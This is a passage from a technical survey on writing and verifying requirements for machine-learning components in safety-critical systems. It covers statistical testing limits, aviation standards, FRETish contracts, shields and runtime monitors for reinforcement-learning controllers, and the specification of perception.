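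Stating the limit per encounter instead of per hour can reduce the testing needed. Demonstrating a rate of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour takes 30 million hours of ordinary driving. If encounters occur once in 10,000 hours, the same limit is 0.001 per encounter, and 3,000 encounters without a failure, on a test track or in simulation, are enough to demonstrate it. This reduction depends on a good estimate of how often encounters occur and on staged encounters that are as difficult as real ones.

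### The argument of 1993

Two papers from 1993 argue that no statistical method can avoid the problem at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered three methods:

- Testing the finished software takes far too long.
- Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which failures become rarer as developers fix faults. At very low rates, the failures needed to fit such a model also take far too long to collect.
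- Several teams can write separate versions of a program, which then vote on each output. The calculated failure rate is tiny only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had found versions that failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, and measuring such shared failures at very low rates takes as long as testing the whole system.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini asked what a rational observer should believe about a system after a successful test. If the observer initially considers all failure rates equally plausible and then sees *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run another *s* hours without failure is *t*/(*t* + *s*). The system therefore has an even chance of running for another *t* hours, but after 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running a billion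 more is only about one in a million. They also considered evidence from good development practice, similar systems and formal proof, and found it too weak to justify figures like 10<sup>-9</sup>.

Civil aviation has avoided the problem because, as Pai explains, its software standards deliberately leave out failure probabilities. They instead demand a more rigorous development process where failures would be worse, and quantitative objectives apply only to hardware. Pai expects regulators to require both a level of rigour and a quantitative objective for learned components, which would make the 1993 argument relevant again. The argument applies particularly to large networks because formal methods do not scale to them, so verification is "forced to rely on testing", as the National Academies put it.

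### How far the replies go

Redundancy can reduce the testing needed. If two detectors each miss one sign in 1,000 and fail independently, together they miss one in a million, and 3,000 encounters without a miss are enough to check each detector. Without the independence assumption, testers would need 3 million such encounters for the pair. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to fail on similar inputs, so the assumption is even harder to defend than it was for separately written programs. EASA's 2024 guidance tells applicants to take particular care with duplicated functions, for example by checking that their errors are uncorrelated.

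A stronger reply is to design the system so that it relies less on the learned component. In the braking system, the crew are the main safeguard and the network is an extra one, so its target error rate is high enough to verify by testing. The two safeguards are still not independent, because fog can hide a sign from both the pilot and the camera, and a crew used to reliable alerts may watch less carefully. EASA (2026) warns in a conference paper that operators may over-trust AI systems and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

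Prior evidence can also replace some testing, and the simple model of belief above counts it as additional clean hours. This works for modest targets. Engineers who need 15,000 clean encounters could count 10,000 from an earlier version of the detector if they could show that the results carry over. That is difficult after retraining, which can change the network's output for any image. Prior evidence does little for a target of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, because after 30,000 hours of clean testing it would have to supply the remaining 2,999,970,000 hours.

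The 1993 argument therefore still holds for the most demanding targets, and nothing about neural networks weakens it. But it does not rule out learned components with targets of around one failure in 10,000 encounters.

### What the aviation standards ask for

The first aviation rules for machine learning do not cover the most demanding targets. The draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 covers nothing above Level C, and EASA's 2024 guidance excludes the two highest levels of criticality. A first ballot on the standard in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE were then aiming to publish it in June 2026, but have since moved the target to the end of December. EUROCAE also plans companion documents on use cases and reinforcement learning for June 2027. According to Ryan, EASA's first proposed rules cover general standards, and a second proposal will apply them to individual areas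 of aviation.

Under the draft standard, developers set system-level requirements for performance, data quality and process. They then define requirements for the learned component and check that these are correct, complete and fit for purpose, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe. According to the committee's slides, a deployed model is software and "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. For a network that errs in 10% of images, "correct" can only mean that it meets its thresholds, so the value of that verdict depends on how engineers chose them.

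EASA's 2024 guidance goes into more detail on this. It suggests that developers:

1. describe the component's inputs, outputs and possible failures
2. choose metrics and provisional thresholds
3. translate the metrics into failure probabilities, with margins for the difference between test results and performance in service
4. calculate how later processing, such as a confirmation rule, changes these probabilities
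5. look for parts of the ODD with unusually high error rates and find ways to reduce the risk there
6. derive the safety requirements

The metrics must give a conservative estimate of the failure probability. The guidance warns that such estimates are averages and acknowledges that it is difficult to link machine learning probabilities to safety analysis. Pai finds that the guidance does not explain how to derive a metric and an acceptable value from an allocated safety objective. The braking case is an attempt to show how.

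Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration thinks the draft standard focuses too much on the development process and too little on the trained model. The agency expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of each model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. Pai's ten requirements deal mainly with expected error. Pai leaves robustness to later work and proposes giving it a share of the permitted error rate.

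EASA also wants applicants to record data in service and check that their design assumptions still hold. For the braking system, that would mean counting the signs an aircraft passes and the hours it flies, because the limit of 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> depends on both.

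## Contracts and runtime monitors for controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Nothing on board can check whether the braking system's network has correctly identified what is in a particular image. When a network chooses actions, however, a program can check each action against a rule before carrying it out. Engineers can then keep "shall" absolute by applying it to the checked action instead of the network's judgement.

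*Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language* (Adelt, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends FRET with templates that produce contracts for learning components in hybrid systems. These systems combine software that acts in steps with physical quantities that change continuously. Each contract pairs assumptions with guarantees. *Software Contracts Meet System Contracts*, the description of a Dagstuhl research seminar in January 2026, gives the example of a robot that avoids moving obstacles if a stated assumption holds.

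Controllers trained by reinforcement learning adjust their behaviour to collect more reward over time. Designers can discourage crashes by penalising them, but *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt et al., 2023) points out that rewarding safe behaviour does not guarantee it.

### From a sentence to a set of allowed actions

Paula Herber's group at the University of Münster studied a water reservoir, one of the cases behind this work. The numbers here are invented. Once a minute, an agent sets the inflow and a limit on how much water customers can draw. The reservoir must never hold less than 100 cubic metres.

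The contract follows what the group calls the threshold pattern: whatever the surroundings do before the next decision, the quantity must stay on the right side of the threshold. For the reservoir, the worst case is that customers draw everything the limit allows. In FRETish, the contract could read:

`whenever decision_due the agent shall immediately satisfy volume + (inflow - limit) * T >= 100`

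T is the time between decisions, here one minute. If the reservoir holds 105 cubic metres, the contract sorts the agent's possible actions like this:

| Inflow per minute | Limit per minute | Worst case after one minute | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 101 | Yes |
| 0 | 8 | 97 | No |
| 0 | 5 | 100 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 105 | Yes |

FRET's usual temporal logic describes what is true at each step but not what happens between steps. Two robots could be a metre apart at two consecutive steps and still have collided in between. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, also covers the time between steps. It describes a system as a program that can contain differential equations, and the formula [α]P means that P is true in every state the program α can reach (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019)).

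For the reservoir, the safety property is `v >= 100 -> [(choose; draw; flow)*] v >= 100`, where v is the volume. If the reservoir starts with enough water, it always has enough, however often the three parts repeat:

- `choose` is `i := *; s := *; ?(i >= 0 & s >= 0 & v + (i - s)*T >= 100)`. It gives the inflow i and the limit s arbitrary values, then discards any that break the contract.
- `draw` is `d := *; ?(0 <= d & d <= s)`. Customers draw water at any rate up to the limit.
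- `flow` is `c := 0; {v' = i - d, c' = 1 & c <= T}`. The volume changes at the rate i − d while a clock c runs for at most T.

After t minutes, the volume is at least v + (i − s)t. This bound lies between v, which was at least 100 when the agent decided, and v + (i − s)T, which the contract requires to be at least 100. The volume therefore stays at 100 or more until the next decision, when the same argument applies.

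### A proof without the network

The network does not appear in the formula. The proof covers every agent that keeps the contract, so it remains valid after retraining, when much of the test evidence for a detector like Pai's would no longer count. A runtime check makes sure that the actions keep the contract:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A monitor puts the proposed action and the measured volume into the contract's inequality.
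3. If the inequality is true, the action goes ahead. If it is false, the monitor substitutes an allowed action, such as a limit of zero.

Researchers call this arrangement a shield. It can also operate during training, when an agent tries actions without knowing their consequences. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses dL to specify which actions an agent may take.

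The Münster group proves its formulas in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for dL in which the user guides the proof and the program checks each step. Full automation is impossible in general because reasoning about hybrid systems is undecidable (Platzer, 2025). FRET already exported requirements to a model checker, but *Adventures in FRET and Specification* reports no automated route to theorem provers such as Event-B. Adelt and colleagues report that their templates, which help to provide such a route for dL, were enough to derive the properties and contracts needed in several case studies. Like the 85% figure for the probability field, this is evidence about what the language can express, but it doesn't show how easily other engineers could write the contracts.

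Engineers could instead try to prove that a particular trained network keeps its contract. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies dL to a neural car controller and uses refinement, a relation between programs that lets a safety proof for one program apply to another. A network proven to keep its contract would never need correcting, but engineers would need a new proof after retraining it.

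### A factory robot and a failing pump

The method began with a robot that crosses a factory floor while other robots move around it. In 2021, the Münster group translated a Simulink model of the factory into dL, replaced the learned part with its contract, and proved that the robot would not collide. The University of Münster's *Service-oriented Abstraction and Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Simulink2dL* lists proofs for two and six other robots, and for a version with a disturbed distance sensor.

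Writing such contracts took a lot of expertise, so in 2022 the group collected reusable patterns. Besides the threshold pattern, these include one that requires a quantity to stay within a range and one that requires it to return after leaving the range. The group applied the patterns to several cases, including cruise control, a water tank and temperature control.

In 2024 it added disruptions, such as sensor noise, late decisions, leaks and pump failures. The models contain no probabilities for these, because the figures are often unavailable. A pump failure may happen at any time, so the proof has to cover every possible sequence of failures and repairs. The probability field, by contrast, requires a model that includes numerical probabilities.

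The system responds by changing its level of service. Each level has one threshold for normal conditions and one for a disruption, and an action must meet both. The second is lower, except when the reservoir supplies no water and the minimum applies in either case. With invented numbers again, in cubic metres:

| Service | Supply per minute | Lowest volume if the pump works | Lowest volume if it fails |
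|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 110 | 105 |
| Degraded | 4 | 105 | 100 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose the reservoir holds 115 and the agent proposes full service with an inflow of 4. After a minute the volume will be at least 111 if the pump works and 107 if it fails, so the contract allows this. If the pump fails, the contract no longer allows full service at 107, because even an inflow of 10 would leave only 109. Degraded service is still possible for a minute. If the pump has not recovered by then, the volume will be down to 103 and the supply will have to stop.

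The group proved ten properties this way, four for the reservoir and six for the robot. One property is that the reservoir still provides degraded service for a set time after a pump fails during full service. The two hardest proofs needed 169 and 259 manual steps and took about two and three person-days. Each of the others took less than one person-day.

A safety contract alone does not make a system useful, since an agent that never supplied any water would satisfy it. For the reservoir, the group added a rule that the volume must rise by a minimum amount at every decision when the pump works, and proved that full service returns. They could not do the same for the robot, because an opponent that stays in the way can block the robot forever.

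### Monitors generated from FRETish

A contract monitor checks an action before it happens. Engineers can also monitor ordinary requirements while a system runs, and NASA has automated much of this. In 2022, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, connected FRET to Copilot, a language for runtime monitors, through a new tool called Ogma. Their example is a rule against stalling (here `speed` stands for the airspeed in metres per second):

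`in flight mode if speed < 100 the aircraft shall within 10 seconds satisfy speed >= 100`

1. FRET translates the sentence into a formula about the past, since a monitor has no access to the future. This one runs to several lines.
2. The engineer says where each variable comes from. Airspeed is an input, and `flight` is defined as an altitude above zero.
3. Ogma turns the formula into a Copilot program, and Copilot turns this into C.
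4. The main application reads the sensors, passes their values to the monitor and calls it at every step. If the requirement is false, the monitor calls a function that the engineer has written to deal with the violation.

The definition of `flight` shows why the second step matters. If it uses altitude above sea level, an aircraft parked at a mountain airport counts as flying too slowly.

The generated code has no loops, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so its memory use and running time are predictable. Perez and colleagues do not give figures for either, but the memory can be estimated from the formula, which refers to what was true exactly ten steps earlier. The monitor therefore has to remember about ten values. If the application called the monitor 50 times a second, a ten-second deadline would require changing the 10 in the formula to 500, because ten steps would last only a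 fifth of a second. The monitor would then have to remember about 500 values, or about 500 bytes at one byte each.

The team tested the monitor in a flight simulator by deliberately stalling an aircraft. The alarm came on after ten seconds below the minimum speed and stayed on after the aircraft recovered. It stayed on because the formula is true only if the requirement has held at every step so far, so one violation makes it permanently false. Such a monitor can record a violation, but it can't signal when a fallback controller should hand control back. It also responds only after the deadline has passed, whereas a contract monitor rejects an action in advance.

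Monitors are useful in testing too. Perez and colleagues attached them to code from two of the ten Lockheed Martin problems and fed it random inputs. The results agreed with the earlier model checking, and the tests found violations within seconds in some cases where the model checkers had timed out. Unlike model checking, though, random testing can't prove that there are no violations.

The same tools also work with ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) recommends monitors for robots that are too complex to verify formally, and warns that errors in a monitor can threaten the whole mission. The team that verified the finished system for the arm that grasps rocket stages used a different tool, ROSMonitoring, which intercepts messages between a robot's components. Its monitors detected violations while the system ran, and the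 team used them both in simulation and on the physical test bed. One requirement was that the position of the spacecraft carrying the arm must never equal the position of its target. A monitor that checked this literally would miss most collisions, because objects touch while their centres are still some distance apart.

R2U2, a monitoring engine from Iowa State University, has run on aircraft, spacecraft and robots. *R2U2 Playground* (Aurandt, Rozier and Jones, 2025) warns that the engine's value depends heavily on correct configuration, and offers a visual tool to help. *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* (Aurandt, Jones and Rozier) describes a Rust version with less overhead. Perez and colleagues named R2U2 as a possible further target for FRET requirements. One of its input languages, Mission-time Linear Temporal Logic, puts a time limit on every operator.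 Monitors need such limits because an "eventually" requirement cannot be violated while the run continues. Many requirements in the earlier FRET case studies used "eventually", so a monitor could report a violation of them only when the mode or the run ended.

### What a monitor cannot observe

The RTX requirement P-017 begins "whenever incursion", where `incursion` means that something is actually on the runway. A monitor on the aircraft has only the detector's output. If an engineer used that output in place of `incursion`, the requirement would become "whenever the detector reports an incursion, it shall report an incursion", which even a detector that never reports anything would satisfy. With a second sensor, the monitor can report when a radar and a camera disagree, but it can't always determine which is wrong. The monitor also can't check the 0.9999 in P-017, because that figure describes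 all possible runs and the monitor observes only one.

Ordinary measurement errors can be handled better with a monitoring language that includes the uncertainty of each sensor. Finkbeiner and Kohn, whose work is listed among the papers of the University of Oldenburg's *Colloquium on Design and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use such a language. Their monitor checks whether any sequence of true values could explain the readings without breaking the requirement. Suppose a reservoir must stay between 100 and 103, and its gauge has a constant but unknown error of up to 2. A reading of 99 is acceptable on its own, because the true value could be 100 or 101, and so is a reading of 104, because the true value could be 102 or 103. Together they prove a violation, because a gauge with a constant error can't read too low once and too high another time. Finkbeiner and Kohn's new algorithm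 examines a complete recording and can find such cases, which the earlier algorithm missed because it checked one step at a time.

Engineers can also build the sensor's error into the contract. Suppose a factory robot must stay at least 1.5 metres from an opponent and decides every half second. Its sensor reads 3 metres, the robot proposes to move at 1.5 metres per second, and the opponent can move at 1 metre per second. In the worst case they end up 1.75 metres apart, so the action seems safe. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres, the worst case is 1.45 metres and the monitor must reject the action.

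This works only if the error has a limit. A laser rangefinder may have one, but a neural network that overlooks an opponent altogether does not. The statistical problem then returns in the contract's assumptions. If the proof and the monitor are correct, the robot can break its safety property only in runs where some assumption fails, so the probability of harm is no greater than the probability of such a failure. Engineers could limit that probability with a separate requirement:

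`the sensor shall with probability >= 0.9998 always satisfy error <= 0.3`

### When no safe action is left

A fallback has to be safe from every state in which it takes over. Setting the limit to zero always works for the simple reservoir, but a moving car needs room to brake. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and has a controller that makes a decision every half second. It needs 25 metres to stop. If the contract only forbids a collision before the next decision, the car could keep its speed 30 metres from an obstacle. By the next decision it would have travelled 10 metres, leaving only 20 metres to brake, which is too short to avoid a collision.

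KeYmaera X could nevertheless prove this contract safe. In dL, a test like the one in `choose` discards every run that fails it. Once the car is too close to stop, it eventually reaches a point where no action passes the test, and the formula doesn't cover what happens next. The contract is vacuously true, as in the example of the unplugged detector. Engineers therefore need a second proof that an allowed action always exists. For the car, the contract has to require enough distance to stop after each decision. At 30 metres, the car would then have to brake at once.

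Even stopping does not always prevent a collision. The Münster proofs for the factory include a contract that the opponents must not collide with the robot, and another that limits their speed. Other robots can have such contracts, but a person is not bound by one and may walk backwards into a stationary robot.

The physical model may also be wrong. Verification gives a high degree of confidence "only if reality matches the verified model" (Platzer, 2018, *Safe reinforcement learning via formal methods*). Suppose the reservoir has an unnoticed leak of 3 cubic metres a minute. With a volume of 105, an inflow of 4 and a limit of 8, the contract predicts at least 101, but the real volume could fall to 98.

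ModelPlex, a method that derives monitors from dL models, partly addresses this problem. A monitor can compare each new measurement with what the model permits, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* describes research on steering a system back towards safety once the model no longer describes its behaviour well. But the monitor detects the leak only after water has been lost, and the original proof doesn't cover the attempt to recover. Including leaks of up to 3 in the contract would prevent this failure by reducing the limit to 6, but customers would get less water on days without a leak.

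### The cost of intervening

Worst-case contracts often forbid actions that would have been harmless. At 103 cubic metres, the contract rejects an inflow of 4 because customers could draw up to 8, which would reduce the volume to 99. If they usually draw 5, the volume would normally fall only to 102. According to the description of *A Systematic Approach for Provably correct Hybrid systems that are Intelligent*, a 2026 to 2029 project by the same group at the University of Münster, this kind of verification often either ignores real uncertainty or is too conservative.

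A shield's effect on performance depends on when it is introduced. In the simulations in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis from Aalborg University, no safety violations occurred with a shield in place. Correcting the actions of agents that had trained without a shield sometimes greatly reduced their performance. Agents that trained with the shield learned to work within its limits, and some outperformed agents that had no shield. For a controller like the reservoir's, engineers should therefore write the contract before training begins.

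Calculating the least restrictive shield automatically would also help, but Brorholt and colleagues describe this as intractable for non-linear hybrid systems and use an approximation. The Münster group has tried a compromise for the reservoir. They prove that the minimum volume is maintained in every case and use statistical methods to estimate how well the agent performs within that limit.

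## Which template constructs survive, compared across the cases

The Münster group proves that the reservoir never runs low but only estimates how well the agent performs. The other studies also mix absolute and statistical requirements, often in a single sentence, and some parts of a sentence are better suited to this mix than others.

### The constructs side by side

The table pairs each construct with the cases that best show what happens to it. An asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the cases and not stated in any of the studies.

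| Construct | With a learned component | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Unchanged* | Lane centring: without this slot, "the lateral error" could belong to any component |
| Shall | Unchanged for ordinary code; needs a rate for a network's correctness* | Aircraft braking: the confirmation rule and the sign detector |
| Always, never | Unchanged for the range of an output; fail for correctness on every input* | Taxiing: the angle range and the centreline limit |
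| While, scope | Unchanged for modes the software sets; changes meaning for outside conditions* | RTX: take-off mode. Taxiing: darkness |
| When, condition | Unchanged for reports; needs a rate for facts about the world* | Dressing robot: collisions |
| If/Then | Unchanged in EARS; an ordinary condition in FRETish | Jet engine: the airspeed fault |
| Where | Unchanged in EARS; changes meaning in FRETish | Jet engine: optional overspeed protection |
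| Immediately | Unchanged without a probability; fails with one* | Dressing robot: collision detection |
| Within | Survives with a number* | RTX: runway incursions |
| Until | Unchanged, but FRETish cannot add a deadline | Engine controller; published probabilistic requirements |
| Eventually | Too weak for duties; for hazards, needs a number and an end to the run* | Grasping arm; taxiing: leaving the taxiway |
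| Response | Unchanged for commands; needs a tolerance for measured quantities* | RTX: the estimate must equal the truth |
| Probability | New in FRETish; needs a population of situations* | RTX: runway incursions |
| Confidence | Fails as part of the sentence* | Lane centring: the undecided slot |
| Metric | Survives with a number for single outputs; dataset scores fail in FRETish* | Lane centring: lateral error. Taxiing: accuracy |
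| Input window | Survives with a number* | Aircraft braking: six detections in 12 images |
| ODD context | Needs the frequency of each condition, or a separate limit for each* | Lane centring: partial domains |

Slots for component names, software modes and product options keep their meaning because engineers define them. Most problems occur in slots that refer to the outside world or to many inputs at once.

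Adding a probability to "always" or "eventually" makes them usable only if the run ends. The formulas that Mavridou and colleagues generate describe endless runs. Suppose a detector has a constant one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error in each hour. On an endless run it will eventually make such an error with probability 1, so it fails `with probability < 0.01 eventually satisfy dangerous_error`. So does every other detector whose hourly risk stays above some fixed positive level, however small. The requirement makes sense for a taxi run if the model includes parking at the end. Otherwise the writer can add a time limit such as `within 36000 ticks`, which is an hour at ten ticks a second.

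If/Then becomes more useful with a learned component, because inputs unlike the training data are a new kind of unwanted event to plan for. FRETish treats "if" like "upon", so the keyword serves as a warning to human readers but doesn't affect the formula.

"Where" is riskier. An EARS writer could use it to specify which trained model an aircraft carries, since each retrained version has its own error rates. In FRETish, `where night_model the controller shall immediately satisfy speed <= 10` would apply only at the first step. The condition triggers the requirement only when it becomes true, and here it is true from the start and stays true.

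A confidence level describes the strength of the test evidence, so it belongs in the test plan, not the requirement. If the requirement included one, one of two identical detectors might comply and the other fail just because testers had tested the first in 3,000 encounters and the second in 300.

A metric fits a FRETish sentence if a single run determines its value. Accuracy on a dataset does not fit, and neither does local robustness, which compares pairs of inputs. Even a metric that fits may be a poor measure of safety. The 2025 survey by Shahbeigi and Hawkins cites work showing that high or low recall does not translate directly into safe or unsafe operation. In their example, missing a speed limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one, but recall counts both misses equally.

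### Facts about the world and reports about it

A condition can describe the world, as in "an obstacle is on the runway", or a report about the world, as in "the detector reports an obstacle". An engineer can tell them apart by asking whether the condition could be true while every onboard signal indicates that it is false. An obstacle could be on the runway even if every signal indicated that the runway was clear, so the first condition describes the world.

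None of the templates distinguishes the true value of a quantity from the system's estimate of it. FRET accepts either one in any condition or response.

The dressing robot's requirements include one of each kind, both from *Plenty to FRET About*:

- `whenever potential_robot_user_collision Robot shall with probability >= 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected`
- `When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued`

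A potential collision in the world triggers the probabilistic requirement, and a report of a detected collision triggers the absolute one. The robot pauses for a real danger only if both requirements are met, but nothing in FRET connects them. The detection variable has a different name in each requirement, and the team put the two requirements in different categories.

None of the 42 requirements in the robot's safety category contains a probability. Nine of the ten probabilistic requirements concern communication, and the tenth, on detecting collisions, is filed under team capabilities. Someone who read only the safety category could conclude that the robot's safety is absolute, when it depends on a detection rate specified in another category.

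The wording of a condition does not always show whether it describes the world or the system's own status. "Loss of user tracking" seems to describe the world, but the robot can act only on its tracker's status. If the tracker has locked on to a coat stand instead of the user, its status is normal and the requirement to stop does not apply.

### Why facts about the world need a rate and a population

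Pai defines a frozen network's probability of failure with a sum over all possible inputs *x*:

P(failure) = Σ wrong(*x*) × P(*x*)

Here wrong(*x*) is 1 if the network's answer to *x* is incorrect and 0 otherwise, and P(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs. Training determines wrong(*x*), but P(*x*) depends on the airport, the season and the time of day. A requirement about the world that gives a rate but no population therefore leaves P(*x*) undefined.

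The population can also change. Pai notes that the miss rate stays constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, so engineers have to consider how long it will stay stable. Pai also expects the rest of the system to pass on only inputs that lie within the ODD and are consistent with the training distribution. A program can reject a single strange image, but detecting that fog has become ten times as common would take records from many flights.

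A condition about a report needs neither a rate nor a population, because the program can read its value directly. Engineers can test the code by ordinary methods, and FRET can pass the requirement to a runtime monitor.

Requirements engineers have long separated statements about the world from specifications of a system's signals, and they use domain assumptions to connect the two. If the assumptions are true and the system meets its specification, the requirement about the world follows. Engineers often don't state the assumption that a simple switch's signal matches the world, because it is almost always true. For a learned detector that assumption is regularly false, so it has to become a requirement that states how often the signal must match the world.

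Joining the two kinds of statement in one sentence gives a requirement such as "If the detector is always right, the aircraft always stops in time." *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* warns about specifications with this structure. If the assumption fails once, the whole specification is true whatever the system does, so one wrong image would make this requirement true for the entire run, even if the brakes failed. The paper introduces more robust versions of PCTL and PCTL\* and shows that they do not increase the complexity of model checking. In FRETish, writers can avoid the problem by requiring a response to each report.

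### One requirement rewritten as three

"When an obstacle is on the runway, the taxi controller shall stop the aircraft" follows the EARS pattern, but the controller has no direct access to the obstacle. It receives a report from a learned detector and a flag from an input monitor, which marks images that look unlike the training data. The sentence can be split into three requirements (all figures are invented, and one tick is 0.1 seconds):

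| | EARS | FRETish |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | When an obstacle on the runway comes within 50 metres, the detector shall report it within 1 second in at least 99.9% of encounters. | `upon obstacle_in_range the detector shall with probability >= 0.999 within 10 ticks satisfy obstacle_reported` |
| Braking | When the detector reports an obstacle, the taxi controller shall apply the brakes until the crew releases them. | `whenever obstacle_reported the taxi_controller shall until crew_release satisfy brakes_on` |
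| Fallback | If the input monitor flags an image as unfamiliar, then the taxi controller shall apply the brakes until the crew releases them. | `whenever unfamiliar_flag the taxi_controller shall until crew_release satisfy brakes_on` |

The detection requirement uses "upon" because one timely report is enough to start the braking. The other two use "whenever" because "upon" combined with "until" would never require braking for a report that first appeared while the crew were pressing the release. With "whenever", the brakes must come on as soon as the crew let go, provided the report is still there.

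The guarantee takes three steps:

1. In each encounter, the detector reports the obstacle within ten ticks with a probability of at least 0.999.
2. The braking requirement holds in every run. If the crew do not press the release, every run with a timely report is therefore also a run with timely braking. The probability of timely braking must be at least as high as that of a timely report, so it is at least 0.999 too.
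3. At 15 metres per second, the aircraft covers 15 metres before the report and 7.5 metres in the half second the brakes take to act. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 18.75 metres. The total is 41.25 metres, which is less than 50.

The aircraft therefore stops before reaching a stationary obstacle in at least 99.9% of encounters. This claim is weaker than the original sentence, but engineers can check it. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would demonstrate the detection rate with 95% confidence. A model checker can verify the braking and fallback requirements, and a monitor can check them on every journey.

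The result depends on assumptions that none of the three sentences states. The staged encounters must match the expected mix of obstacles, weather and light. The obstacle must not first appear at 20 metres, for example by rolling out from behind a parked vehicle. The runway must also be dry. If the brakes achieved only 3 metres per second squared on a wet surface and the detector took the full second to report, the aircraft would need 60 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle, despite meeting all three requirements.

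### What the fallback adds

Suppose the detector just meets its requirement, and the input monitor flags eight of the ten encounters that the detector misses:

| Outcome | Per 10,000 encounters | Must the controller brake? |
|---|---|---|
| Timely report | 9,990 | Yes, under the braking requirement |
| No timely report, but a timely flag | 8 | Yes, under the fallback requirement |
| Neither | 2 | No |

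The aircraft now stops in 99.98% of encounters, but the three requirements still guarantee only 99.9%. Nothing in them says how often the monitor must raise its flag, so a monitor that never did would comply. To claim the higher figure, engineers need a requirement on the detector and the monitor together:

`upon obstacle_in_range the perception shall with probability >= 0.9998 within 10 ticks satisfy obstacle_reported | unfamiliar_flag`

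Demonstrating this would take about 15,000 failure-free encounters, but engineers would not have to assume that the detector and the monitor fail independently, because the test measures their failures together. The figure of eight in ten may be optimistic, since networks also make mistakes on images that look ordinary.

Engineers also need a limit on false reports and flags, or the aircraft might never move:

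`the perception shall with probability >= 0.99 for 6000 ticks satisfy (obstacle_reported | unfamiliar_flag) => obstacle_in_range`

This allows an unnecessary stop in at most 1% of ten-minute taxi runs. The limit matters for safety too, because an aircraft that stops on an active runway may be in the path of one that is landing. The fallback needs its own hazard analysis, which might favour slowing down and alerting the tower.

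The detection requirement would also accept a detector that missed a van but reported a nearby shadow, because `obstacle_reported` is a single true-or-false variable. This is harmless as long as any report stops the aircraft, but it would be dangerous for a controller that steers around obstacles. Requirements for such a controller would need to refer to each obstacle separately, and FRETish has no way to say "for every obstacle". *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a first-order temporal logic, which can express statements about every object of some kind. Engineers would have to write formulas in that logic without FRET's help.

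### Other ways to specify a learned component

*A Comprehensive Analysis of Methods to Write Requirements for Machine Learning Components* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2023) compares natural language with user stories, use cases, behavioural diagrams, formal methods and the use of data as requirements, and proposes a method based on tables. It starts from the premise that testable requirements are hard to write when nobody knows a network's outputs in advance.

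A working group of Ford, General Motors and Stellantis has tried a longer document, with guidelines set out in *DL-SPICE* (Li, Ramesh and Upadhyay, 2023). The guidelines call for details of the sensor, assumptions about its input, known sources of noise, the ODD, performance metrics and examples likely to fool the network, such as banners with pictures of people.

Much of this would help with the taxi controller, because it records assumptions that EARS and FRETish have no slot for. One sample specification limits motion blur to 20 pixels and sets a minimum illumination of 0.1 lux. A program could estimate blur from the image itself, so the blur limit could become a condition on what that program reports. The sample also sets a minimum signal-to-noise ratio, measured by comparing an image with a clean original. Testers can do this in the laboratory, but a car on the road has no clean original.

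With the document, requirements still need careful wording. In the same sample, the camera "will detect and classify" vehicles up to 100 metres away in all weather conditions. This sentence specifies range and weather but no rate. Li and colleagues ask for accuracy and recall in a separate section, so a reader has to work out which figure applies to which sentence.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins also review requirements on data, which commonly cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. These complement a sentence like the detection requirement, whose population determines what the test data must contain. But balance can conflict with a rate. Developers may include extra night images in training so that the network learns from them. A test set with the same mix would give the wrong overall rate unless testers adjusted for how common night journeys are.

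One approach in the survey avoids defining objects by requiring the network to recognise an object in a changed image if a human driver still can. Like local robustness, this requirement concerns pairs of images, but human judgement decides which changes count. It suits testing, though it does not limit the network's errors on the original images.

For traceability, Shahbeigi and Hawkins favour satisfaction arguments, which explain why a set of lower-level requirements is enough to meet the one above. The three steps for the taxi controller are a small example. FRET's links between parent and child requirements can't record this reasoning, so engineers would have to keep it elsewhere.

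### Can a sentence specify perception?

A sceptic could reply that the detection requirement still contains the word "obstacle", and that only the training data determine what the network treats as one. The survey partly supports this objection. It describes "pedestrian" as an "inherently unspecifiable concept" and reports an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their labels matched. It also cites a proposal to replace low-level requirements with the training dataset, network architecture and training settings.

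That proposal is reasonable for the detailed design, since nobody can write down how each pixel should affect the output. It works less well for safety requirements. If the dataset is the specification, nothing can be missing from it, and a training set without deer would specify a detector that ignores deer. Engineers can call the omission a mistake only if they have a separate statement of what the detector is for.

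That statement does not have to be complete. The survey recommends partial specification, an approach from Salay and Czarnecki in which engineers write down the properties they can define and leave the rest to learning. Several requirements from the cases already work this way:

- The lane-centring study uses a length of 30 centimetres to rule out road debris and fragments of worn paint. Shahbeigi and colleagues did not have to define everything that makes a lane marking recognisable.
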